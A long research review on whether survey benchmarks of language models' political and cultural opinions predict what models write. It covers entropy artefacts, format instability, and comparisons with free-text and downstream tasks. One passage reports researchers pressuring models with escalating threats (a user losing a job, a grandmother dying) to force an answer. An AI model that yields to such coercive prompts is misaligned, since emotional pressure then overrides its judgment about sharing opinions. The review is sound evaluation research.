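A model that answers almost at random scores higher with a group whose answers are spread evenly across the options than with a group that mostly agrees. Suppose a model gives each of four ordered options a probability of 0.25. One group is divided, with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and another mostly agrees, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. On the OpinionQA formula, the model scores 0.93 with the divided group and 0.70 with the other, even though it favors none of the options.

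The researchers found this pattern in the real benchmarks. A model's alignment with a group generally rose with the entropy of the group's answers, both for the 60 groups in OpinionQA and for the national populations in GlobalOpinionQA. This accounts for several of the original findings. In the Pew surveys, low earners, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly spread answers of the income, ideology and religion groups respectively, and the OpinionQA base models matched these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people give the least evenly spread answers in their categories, which would explain why even base models matched them badly.

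The Wasserstein score rewards near-even answers, which probably also explains why the tiny base model ada outscored text-davinci-003, although the paper doesn't discuss that case. But small models had the strongest preference for option A, which makes their uncorrected answers less even, so this explanation holds only if ada spread its probability more than most models its size. Either way, ada's high score with political moderates is poor evidence that it had absorbed moderate opinions.

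Santurkar and colleagues had checked for such problems by repeating their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and they report that their results held. Both findings can be true. If a model's answers have little to do with the question, it will keep matching the most divided groups however the researcher words or orders the prompt, because the groups' own answers don't change. The ranking of groups would then be reliable but would depend more on the groups than on the model.

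This account fits base models better than the instruction-tuned models that people use. Before the correction for order, three large instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) didn't show the link between alignment and entropy on the Pew questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* also suggests that the liberal shift after human feedback could be an artefact of answer biases. That seems less convincing for text-davinci-003, which is presumably responding to the content, because it puts over 99 per cent of its probability on one option and keeps its profile when the options are reordered.

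### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They examined three assumptions behind the claim that a model is aligned with a culture. Stability means the alignment stays the same when only the form of the question changes. Extrapolability means alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective.

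To test stability, they took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point answer scales and complete data for 15 countries. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. They then rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1. Changes of format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing a scale could therefore move a model further than a typical country is from the international average, easily enough to change which country it seems to match.

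Khan and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't ask about values directly, so they built a simulated hiring task. They began with 813 cover letters for technology jobs and the six dimensions of national culture devised by Geert Hofstede. One of these runs from individualism to collectivism, and another, power distance, concerns how far people accept unequal power. For each dimension they picked 100 letters at random and had GPT-4o rewrite each in two opposite tones, with an instruction to keep the content and length. The models then rated the 600 pairs, while the researchers varied four features of the request:

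- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each on its own
- whether it gave two or three sentences of reasons before the rating
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

The table shows how far each change shifted the ratings. An asterisk marks a shift unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05). The comparison and reasons columns show the gap between two conditions, and the scale and role columns show the spread among three, so sizes are best compared within a column.

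| Cultural dimension | Comparison or single rating | Reasons or none | Length of scale | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.178 | 0.069* | 0.293* |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.487* | 0.088* | 0.064 |
| Long-term or short-term outlook | 0.053 | 0.770* | 0.067* | 0.367* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.283* | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.046* | 0.106 |
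| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.298 | 0.043* | 0.338* |

Of the 24 shifts, 14 pass the test. Asking for reasons had the largest effects, especially on whether the models preferred letters with a long-term or short-term outlook. Preferences about power distance hardly changed.

Some of the instability may have reasonable explanations. A job applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter, although Khan and colleagues chose these roles because they thought the two should not differ. GPT-4o wrote both versions of every letter, so if it tended to write better in one tone, the ratings would partly reflect writing quality.

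The experiment is relevant to the second reliability in the attenuation formula, that of the hiring preferences. If those preferences change with the format of the request, even a perfectly stable survey score could predict them only loosely. The experiment doesn't compare survey answers with hiring preferences, so it can't show whether a survey predicts hiring.

The set of answer options can matter as much as their order. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. Its answers formed a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time.

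They conclude that the format largely produces such answers. The forced choice may instead pick up a slight lean that the model can avoid stating when it has a neutral option. These explanations lead to different predictions about how GPT-4o would rank, say, requests for aid from two countries, but the study doesn't include such a task.

To test extrapolability, the researchers had each of the five models answer a 24-question survey of Hofstede's dimensions as a typical person from each of 13 countries, which gave 65 simulated countries. They sorted these into clusters using all six dimensions, sorted them again using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well the clusters agreed. Agreement was near chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more, on an index where 1 means identical clusters. Some of that rise is automatic because the smaller sets are part of the full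 one. Data from real people showed the same pattern, so the failure is not peculiar to models. Knowing how individualist a real country is doesn't reveal much about its other values either.

OpinionQA's results by topic suggest the same about a model's default profile. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group a model matched best often changed from topic to topic. For text-ada-001, the least consistent model, the best match overall was also the best match on 39 per cent of topics on average, compared with 57.5 per cent for text-davinci-003.

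The most consistent model was ada, at 62 per cent. A model that answers almost at random would match the most divided groups on topic after topic, so ada's consistency may be another effect of entropy. (Santurkar and colleagues add that a patchwork of views need not be a fault, since people have them too.)

Khan and colleagues tested steerability by asking the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They used a plain instruction and a prompt that software had optimised with examples of real human answers. With the plain instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With the optimised prompt, the ratio was 1.94, so on this measure other countries' answers were still a better guide to a country's opinions than the models' answers were.

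The ratios probably exaggerate the failure. National averages tend to lie close together, while a model that picks one point on a four-point scale will often be some way from any of them, as would an individual citizen. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that much of the distance depended on the prompt. Khan and colleagues don't claim that survey-based evaluation is invalid in principle, and they allow that the three assumptions may hold in narrower circumstances.

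### Getting an answer and scoring it

A model can also answer the same question in different ways. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický put 143 WVS questions to four models with seven to nine billion parameters, in English, German and Czech. The models either gave a number immediately or explained their reasoning first. He generated the answers either by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, or by sampling, which draws tokens at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often.

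Mistral 7B's score depended heavily on the decoding method. When the model reasoned before answering, the mean squared difference between its answers and the average American answers was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. On the same questions, sampling made the model look about as close to Americans as another Western country is, while greedy decoding made it look nearly three times as far from them as Germany is from Iran.

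One answer per question is also too few. Libovický found that the mean squared difference took about 100 samples to stabilize and the Kullback–Leibler divergence took several hundred, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

These two metrics don't always give similar results. The mean squared difference compares average answers, whereas the divergence compares whole distributions. Across languages, countries and ways of answering, the correlation between the metrics was 0.832 for Mistral but only 0.276 for LLaMA 3. A researcher looking for the setting in which LLaMA 3 best matches a country could easily pick a different one with each metric.

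A model can also match people's average answers without matching how their answers correlate. Libovický had each model complete the questionnaire in a single conversation, treated each conversation as one respondent, and compared the correlations between answers with those among people. The distance between these patterns ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations. Mistral's distance from Americans was 1.62 in the same setting that gave its best averages. Its answers were too strongly correlated, so opinions that are only loosely linked in people almost always appeared together. On this measure, these models do show the composition gap that sceptics describe, but all four are small and dated, and current models may do better.

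Some evidence suggests that larger models and certain ways of getting an answer give more consistent results across versions of a question. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. The models had to predict how a described person in the United States or Germany had voted or answered questions about social change. Each question came in four versions, with the options written out or labelled, and in the original or reverse order. The researchers measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

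| How the researcher gets the answer | Models of 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choice from the valid options only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Written percentages for every option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

First-token probabilities, which OpinionQA uses, became no more stable as the models grew, while the other three methods improved greatly. Ahnert and colleagues advise against methods based on token probabilities, which also tended to match the human data less well. They found no consistent benefit from having models reason before answering, whereas Libovický recommends it, so researchers do not agree on the best procedure. Ahnert and colleagues studied the use of models to simulate people, and they leave open whether their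 results apply to benchmarks of the models themselves.

### What a model picks and what it estimates

Written percentages, called a verbalized distribution in the first section, are often closer to human opinion than letter probabilities are, but the two may not measure the same thing.

An experiment in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* shows that the way a question is asked can affect the result. Researchers told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails should have matched the stated odds, but they were far off. The model did much better when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds. A poor distribution over answer letters therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

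The same gap appeared with opinion data. The researchers scored models by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make two distributions equal. GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.229 away from the human ones, but its letter probabilities were 0.550 away, worse than the 0.363 for an even split across the options. Temperature scaling, which flattens a distribution that is too concentrated, reduced the distance for GPT-4's letter probabilities to 0.273 but helped Llama 3 70B little. These models predate 2025, but the stated percentages were already about as accurate as people's guesses. On the two datasets with a human comparison, GPT-4's distance was 0.204 and paid annotators' was 0.250.

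*Speak vs. Know* asked three open models to answer WVS questions as people from 66 countries and regions. The option a model gave the highest written percentage differed from its most probable answer letter on 37 per cent of questions. Alignment scores ranged from 0.843 to 0.875 for the written percentages and from 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities. But the top answers from the two methods matched the most common human answer about equally often. The written percentages scored higher mostly because their spread was closer to that of human answers. Letter probabilities bunched on one or two options, while the percentages were slightly flatter than real opinion.

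The entropy problem returns when a model gives flat percentages. When OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the three models, gave percentages without any instruction to imitate a country, Mongolia was its second-best match of the 66, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that hedges with flat percentages will match them well. The same artefact made OpinionQA's base models look close to moderates, and it appears here with a newer model and a different way of getting the answer.

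The paper proposes a weighted mixture of the two distributions that mostly keeps the model's most likely letter and the general shape of its percentages. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture's top answer matched the most likely letter 95.6 per cent of the time, up from 71.6 per cent for the percentages alone. The mixture was slightly less accurate, as the distance from human opinion rose from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent. With the mixture, Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo.

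They also compared alignment scores with results on BLEnD, a separate test of everyday cultural knowledge. Across the 11 countries in both datasets, models tended to know more about countries with which they had higher alignment scores. The correlations ranged from about 0.49 to 0.86, depending on the model, the task and the type of distribution. The mixture gave the highest correlation in 7 of 12 comparisons. But with only 11 countries, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.88, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little. Because BLEnD tests knowledge, this result also doesn't show that the alignment score predicts which values a model favours.

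The paper calls letter probabilities the model's "behavior distribution" because, under greedy decoding, the model outputs the most likely letter. Behaviour in this sense covers only the option a model picks in a questionnaire, and the text a model writes can differ even from that choice.

### What better measurement can repair

Several of these faults have technical remedies. Researchers can average over the orders of the options, draw a hundred or more answers instead of one, and report more than one metric. They can also publish the score that random answers would get with each group, so that readers can see how much of a match comes from the group being divided. If the errors in different formats are independent, averaging over four formats raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. In the example of the survey and the essays, this would raise the observed correlation from 0.38 to 0.48.

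Averaging over answer orders removes the order bias. A base model's near-even split is then very stable, but it doesn't help predict which side the model would take in an essay.

Averaging results across question formats is also the wrong remedy when the format really changes the model's answers. If a model favoured applicants with a long-term outlook only when it had to give reasons, the average would not describe its behaviour in either format. A company whose hiring software asks for reasons would need the result for that format. The more closely a test has to resemble the intended use, the less useful a general opinion survey is as a substitute for testing the model on the task itself.

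A more accurate estimate of Egyptian opinion won't show which view the model itself takes, and work on stability can't establish how strongly benchmark scores correlate with behavior. The example assumed a true correlation of 0.6. If the actual correlation is close to zero, even a perfectly reliable benchmark will predict almost nothing about behavior. To measure the correlation, researchers have to observe what models do outside the questionnaire.

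## Do multiple-choice answers match what the model writes?

OpinionQA measures the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, but someone using a chat model sees a written reply. The smallest change to this test is to ask the same question and let the model write its answer. If the written answer disagrees with the letter probabilities even on the same question, those probabilities are unlikely to predict the opinions it expresses in an essay.

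A model's multiple-choice answer can differ from what it writes because its reply may not begin with a letter. Suppose the model's next token is "Sure" with a probability of 0.7, "I" with 0.2, C with 0.06 and A with 0.04. The benchmark ignores "Sure" and "I", rescales the rest and records a probability of 0.6 for C. But the reply will probably begin with "Sure" and may then choose A, or it may begin with "I" and then decline to answer.

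Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable option letter differs from the answer it writes. They put 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, all now outdated, and shuffled the options ten times. A classifier, which was 99 per cent accurate on hand-labelled replies, identified the option chosen in each written reply. The two answers differed 66.2 per cent of the time for the smallest version of Llama 2 Chat and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals accounted for much, but not all, of the mismatch.

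Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Showing them an example of the format could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent under the strict instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

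Wang and colleagues also tested models on MMLU, a knowledge test in which every question has a correct answer. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0 per cent on its written answers and 34.9 per cent on its letters. The mismatch therefore isn't limited to opinions, and in this case the written answers better reflected what the model could do. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt.

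Researchers can fix this fault fairly easily by reading the reply, as Wightman and colleagues did with current models, but a reply that picks one of Pew's options is still an answer to a survey.

### Taking the options away

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models the Political Compass Test and removed its survey format in stages. The test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or disagree, strongly or not, and cannot stay neutral. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test, ten forced the models to choose an option.

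The researchers first showed ten models the options without requiring them to choose one. Four models never made a valid choice, and none made one for more than 75.8 per cent of the propositions. The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-3.5 models now chose an option at least 80.6 per cent of the time, but the two GPT-4 models still almost never did.

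Next, they tested one version each of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which both complied well, with the opening question reworded in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across these wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but rewording the question could move them further than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on it.

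Finally, the researchers removed the answer options and told the two models to take a clear stance in a blog post, a podcast or a similar format. On about a third of the test's propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text.

No proposition changed in the other direction. Random errors would almost certainly have produced changes in both directions, so the format seems to have had a systematic effect. The models may have agreed too often when given a scale, or disagreed too often when writing at length. If so, researchers could correct the survey answers for this bias, and the corrected answers might predict the text better than the raw ones did.

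The free-text answers were also generally further to the right on economics and more libertarian on social questions. This shift may come from disagreeing more often rather than from a change of outlook. Disagreeing with a left-wing proposition counts as a move to the right, so the direction of such a shift would depend on how the propositions were worded.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a way to compare models at scale, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many political tests. This reasonably supports the test's broad classification, which also stayed the same after the rewording. But Rozado's evidence, like that of Perez and Hartmann, compares questionnaires with one another, not with essays the models write.

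### Newer models in a national role

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, applied a similar design to five newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered as a 52-year-old, university-educated married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The researchers used ten WVS questions and the 24 questions behind Hofstede's cultural dimensions, with four levels of constraint:

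- the original options or scale
- the same options or scale in reverse
- an open question about a proposition, with an instruction to take a clear stance
- the same open question, with an invitation to answer freely

GPT-4o then converted the open answers into survey options. The table shows WVS scores for English prompts, averaged across the five models. The score gives partial credit for answers close to the human one, and 100 is a perfect match.

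| Country | Original options | Reversed options | Open, clear stance | Open, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a culture better when researchers constrain them less. The results for the United States support this, but those for Germany and Bangladesh are mixed. An open format gave the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. Two of the four formats are open, so picking the best format at random each time would favour an open one in at least 10 combinations about 15 per cent of the time.

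Individual scores moved much more than the averages. DeepSeek-R1's match with Germany fell from 89 with the original options to 62 when the model had to take a clear stance. With only ten questions, a few different answers can change a score that much.

On the Hofstede questions, the researchers correlated each model's results on the six dimensions with each country's. For the United States, both open formats gave higher correlations than both closed ones in all five models. But across all three countries, only three of the 60 correlations from English prompts were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level.

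The open versions also changed the questions themselves. The WVS asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, but the open version asked for an opinion on the claim that it is always justifiable. The open Hofstede questions also asked about claims, for example that pleasant colleagues are of the utmost importance "for the Germans". This wording invites an estimate of German opinion, whereas the closed question asks the imaginary German for his own. The experiment therefore shows how fragile a simulated national profile can be, but it can't isolate the effect of the answer format. It also doesn't test whether a model that plays no role would take the same stance in a survey and an essay.

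### Refusals and balanced answers

Models often reply to political questions without taking a side. In the Political Compass experiment, Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which a model had not made a valid choice. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't hold an opinion, but only six refused to answer. Sixty-three presented arguments on both sides, and 22 argued for one side. A benchmark that counts all 100 as missing answers leaves out the slant in those 22.

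When Santurkar and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on OpinionQA, it refused only about 2 per cent of the time. In a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused up to 51.4 per cent of the time on OpinionQA questions. By then, developers had trained some models to avoid opinions on sensitive subjects. The two studies also measured refusal differently. Santurkar and colleagues looked at the probability of the "Refused" option, while Wang and colleagues also counted written replies that declined to answer.

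A forced-choice survey can make a model's lean look much stronger than it is in the model's written replies, where the model can refuse or give a balanced answer. For example, a model might support stricter gun laws 90 per cent of the time when forced to choose, but set out both sides in 80 per cent of its replies when people ask about gun laws. If the remaining replies follow its forced choices, only 18 per cent of all its replies argue for stricter laws and 2 per cent argue against them. The survey would predict the direction of the lean correctly, but most users would never see that lean.

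A researcher who compares survey answers with written text has to decide how to count the eight balanced replies. Leaving them out makes the survey look accurate, while placing them at the midpoint makes it look badly wrong. It seems better to predict whether the model takes a side separately from which side it takes. A forced choice can help predict only which side it takes.

Developers now train models to be balanced. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024, including discussing abortion or gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". To answer a survey question, a model has to give the kind of opinion that this training discourages, but it can help a user write an essay without giving its own.

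That may explain why refusal rates differ so much between settings. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer in about a fifth of its replies to Wightman and colleagues' survey questions. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent of Anthropic's political writing and analysis requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent. The models and tests differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a high refusal rate on a survey doesn't mean a model will refuse as often in ordinary use.

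Refusals can also vary with the role a model plays. Kabir and colleagues could not match about 5 per cent of the unconstrained answers to any option when models played a German, and 7 per cent when they played an American. They matched every answer for Bangladesh and for the Philippines, which they added as a check. Most of the unmatched answers concerned God or abortion, and a typical one called faith a private matter. Kabir and colleagues think this pattern accurately reflects secular, individualistic societies. The cause could also be the models' ordinary caution, which may persist more in Western roles.

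### Slant in ordinary requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a stronger test, *IssueBench*, from what people ask chatbots to write in real conversations. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as requests for an essay, a poem or a film script. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which makes 2.49 million prompts in total.

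The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from late 2024 and collected five replies to each prompt. Another model labelled the replies on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals. If at least half of a model's replies to the neutral wording had the same label, the researchers counted that label as the model's default stance.

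GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It took a side on 111 of these, for example by favouring gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, and was neutral on the other 69. It was almost always neutral about the ethics of abortion, where a forced-choice survey would have recorded a position.

For 20 issues, the researchers also had answers that Democratic and Republican voters had volunteered on a website. They calculated net support, which runs from −1 if everyone is against to 1 if everyone is in favour. The models' net support differed from Democrats' by about 0.3 on average and from Republicans' by 0.8. According to Harrison (2025), a Stanford study also found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' discussions of contentious topics.

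Santurkar and colleagues also found a broadly liberal lean in OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, which is some evidence that the lean isn't just a product of the multiple-choice format. But the two studies covered different models and issues, and Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with voters' opinions, not with the same models' survey answers. So we can't tell from their results how often a model's survey answer predicts the stance of its essay.

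They do suggest that it would be hard to rank these models by slant using a survey. The average difference between any two models' stances was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was very little variation to predict. Chinese politics was the main exception. Qwen, developed in China, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions there, while the other models were critical. A general alignment score would probably hide a difference confined to so few issues.

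The user's instructions also mattered more than the models' defaults. Most of GPT-4o-mini's replies were favourable on 167 of the 212 issues with the positive wording, and unfavourable on 197 with the negative wording. A model's own lean therefore matters most when the user hasn't specified a side. Some of that lean remained even when the user had. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote wholly unfavourable ones on request (a correlation of −0.65).

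Anthropic's evaluation tests how a model treats users on opposite sides. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican positions on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Test conditions differed slightly, as some models ran with their developers' standing instructions and others without, and Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

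OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. For each of 100 topics there is a neutral question, and a mild and an emotionally charged one from both the liberal and the conservative side. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
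- covering one side unfairly
- refusing without good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138 for bias, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. The models were least neutral when answering charged questions from the liberal side. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask slanted political questions.

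OpenAI criticises multiple-choice tests for covering too little of everyday use, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic compares its own results with survey scores. Such a comparison would need careful interpretation, because the companies' evaluations mostly measure whether a model treats different sides fairly. A model that always chooses stricter gun laws in a survey could still write equally good essays for both sides. It would look partisan on OpinionQA and score very well on Anthropic's test, and both results could be correct.

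*IssueBench* comes closer to what a test of prediction needs because it records the stance of the text that models write. A researcher could turn its 212 issues into survey questions, ask the same eight models, and measure how often their answers match the default stance of their writing.

### Can free text serve as the standard?

Defenders of surveys can reply that free text is also an imperfect measure of a model's opinions. A person or, more often, another language model has to classify the stance of each essay, and that stance may change with the prompt.

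The judges seem to make too few errors to explain the main mismatches. In the Political Compass experiment, answers changed on a third of the propositions, but GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels for 99 per cent of Mistral's answers and 100 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Kabir and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's conversions by hand and found 95.7 per cent accuracy.

The judge is more reliable on the direction of a text's lean than on its strength. On the five-point scale in *IssueBench*, it scored 0.77 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" and "mostly" favourable into one label and did the same for unfavourable. The judge almost never confused favourable texts with unfavourable ones.

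Even-handedness is harder still to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs in Anthropic's test, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar evaluation. But two models can agree because they miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement relevant to refusals: GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply had only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair down. The graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

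The objection about prompts is stronger. When Röttger and colleagues varied the open-ended request, GPT-3.5 still took opposite sides on 13 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 10. Those counts were lower than in the multiple-choice version, where GPT-3.5 did so on 23 and Mistral on 14, but the researchers caution that the improvement may only reflect a general tendency to disagree in free text. A single essay per topic is therefore too noisy to use as an outcome measure.

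*IssueBench* uses a thousand templates to reduce that noise by averaging over many requests. But as with surveys, an average can hide real differences between settings. Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about a model's values in a particular use rather than in general, and backing those claims with tests that vary the prompts.

Even for people, a questionnaire can be a weak guide to what matters to them in a concrete situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. The participants then chose realistic dilemmas, ranked the values that should guide a response and wrote the response. When two of the ten values were relevant to a dilemma, a person's questionnaire answers correctly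 predicted which they would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

One reason is that participants' priorities changed with the topic. On average, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions of law and rights, but less in decisions about their own lives. The study may also understate the link, because it used dilemmas in which reasonable people could rank the values differently and relied on a language model to match the values participants chose to the ten on the questionnaire. It also covers only broad values, and a specific opinion, such as one about gun laws, may carry over better.

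Yao and colleagues made this comparison only for people, but it matters for how to interpret a high alignment score. A model could reproduce Japanese questionnaire answers perfectly, and write text fully consistent with those answers, yet still give a family advice that few Japanese people would give.

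## Do higher scores go with different results on downstream tasks?

*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, the paper that introduced DOVE, directly tested whether alignment scores predict how models rank on other tasks. It scored twelve models with GlobalOpinionQA, WVS questions and four other methods, then correlated the scores with the models' ability to recognise offensive comments. The average correlation for GlobalOpinionQA was −0.13, so models that matched a country's opinions better were, if anything, slightly worse at the task.

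### Scores and offensive comments

The twelve models have between 7 billion and 22 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all are free to download. China, Japan, South Korea and the United States each produced three of them. Each method gave each model a separate alignment score for every country the method covered.

For the outcome, the models read comments and answered yes or no to whether each was offensive. What people find offensive depends partly on their values, so a model that shares a country's values should draw the line roughly where people there do. The researchers used five datasets:

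- COLD has 5,323 Chinese comments from the platforms Zhihu and Weibo.
- JOLFCC has 1,825 Japanese posts, with labels based partly on court rulings.
- KOLD has 4,043 Korean comments from a news site and YouTube.
- HateXplain has 2,015 English posts from Twitter and Gab.
- D3CODE has 596 English comments, each rated by people from all four countries.

The performance measure was F1, which combines the share of offensive comments that a model catches with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. DOVE had the highest average correlation with F1, at 0.32. CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about Hofstede's cultural dimensions, averaged 0.24, and WVS averaged 0.16. NormAd, which asks about etiquette, averaged 0.01. NaVAB, which tests agreement with statements by national figures and organisations, averaged −0.21, the only average below GlobalOpinionQA's.

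According to a summary of *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* on the conference website, DOVE "predicted culturally related model behavior more accurately than existing methods". The behaviour was answering yes-or-no questions about comments. This is a real but narrow use of language models, so the result is little evidence that DOVE predicts how they write essays or give advice.

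### How DOVE scores an essay

To compare people's writing with a model's, the researchers collected 15,213 blog posts, essays, forum answers and similar texts from the four countries and sorted them into 824 topics, such as the role of money in people's lives. The model being tested also writes about each topic. GPT-5.2 then reads every text and lists, in short sentences, the values its author endorses.

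Software matches these sentences to a codebook of 213 values, including filial devotion, financial prudence and individual autonomy. To build the codebook, the researchers grouped similar sentences from about 10,700 texts, then split values that came up too often and merged those that rarely came up. They judged each version mainly by how well a model could reconstruct the original texts from their topics and values.

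One topic is how parents should manage children's computer use. An essay by Llama 4 Maverick came out as 80 per cent child digital safety, and the rest was split between digital self-control and responsible parenting. A Chinese author's text came out as 36 per cent child digital safety and 27 per cent child autonomy, with smaller shares for mutual respect, curiosity and encouragement.

DOVE averages these shares separately over all of a country's texts and all of the model's texts, then measures the distance between the two averages. The calculation resembles the Wasserstein distance in OpinionQA, but it moves shares between values instead of answer options. A move adds less to the distance when the two values are similar in meaning or often appear together in human writing, and some of the shares may go unmatched. A smaller distance gives a higher final score.

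The method depends on how well GPT-5.2 extracts values from the texts. In a check on 50 texts, human annotators judged 90.6 per cent of the extracted value statements appropriate, but GPT-5.2 captured all the core values in only 80 per cent of the texts. Replacing GPT-5.2 with a weaker model lowered DOVE's average correlation only slightly, to about 0.28.

### What lies behind the averages

The paper reports one average for each method, but its appendix lists every model's scores. The separate correlations in the table come from recalculating with those scores, which reproduces the reported averages. The last three rows show how two reasonable changes affect the averages.

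| Dataset | GlobalOpinionQA | WVS | DOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD (China) | −0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| JOLFCC (Japan) | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| KOLD (South Korea) | −0.56 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| HateXplain (United States) | 0.11 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| D3CODE (all four countries) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
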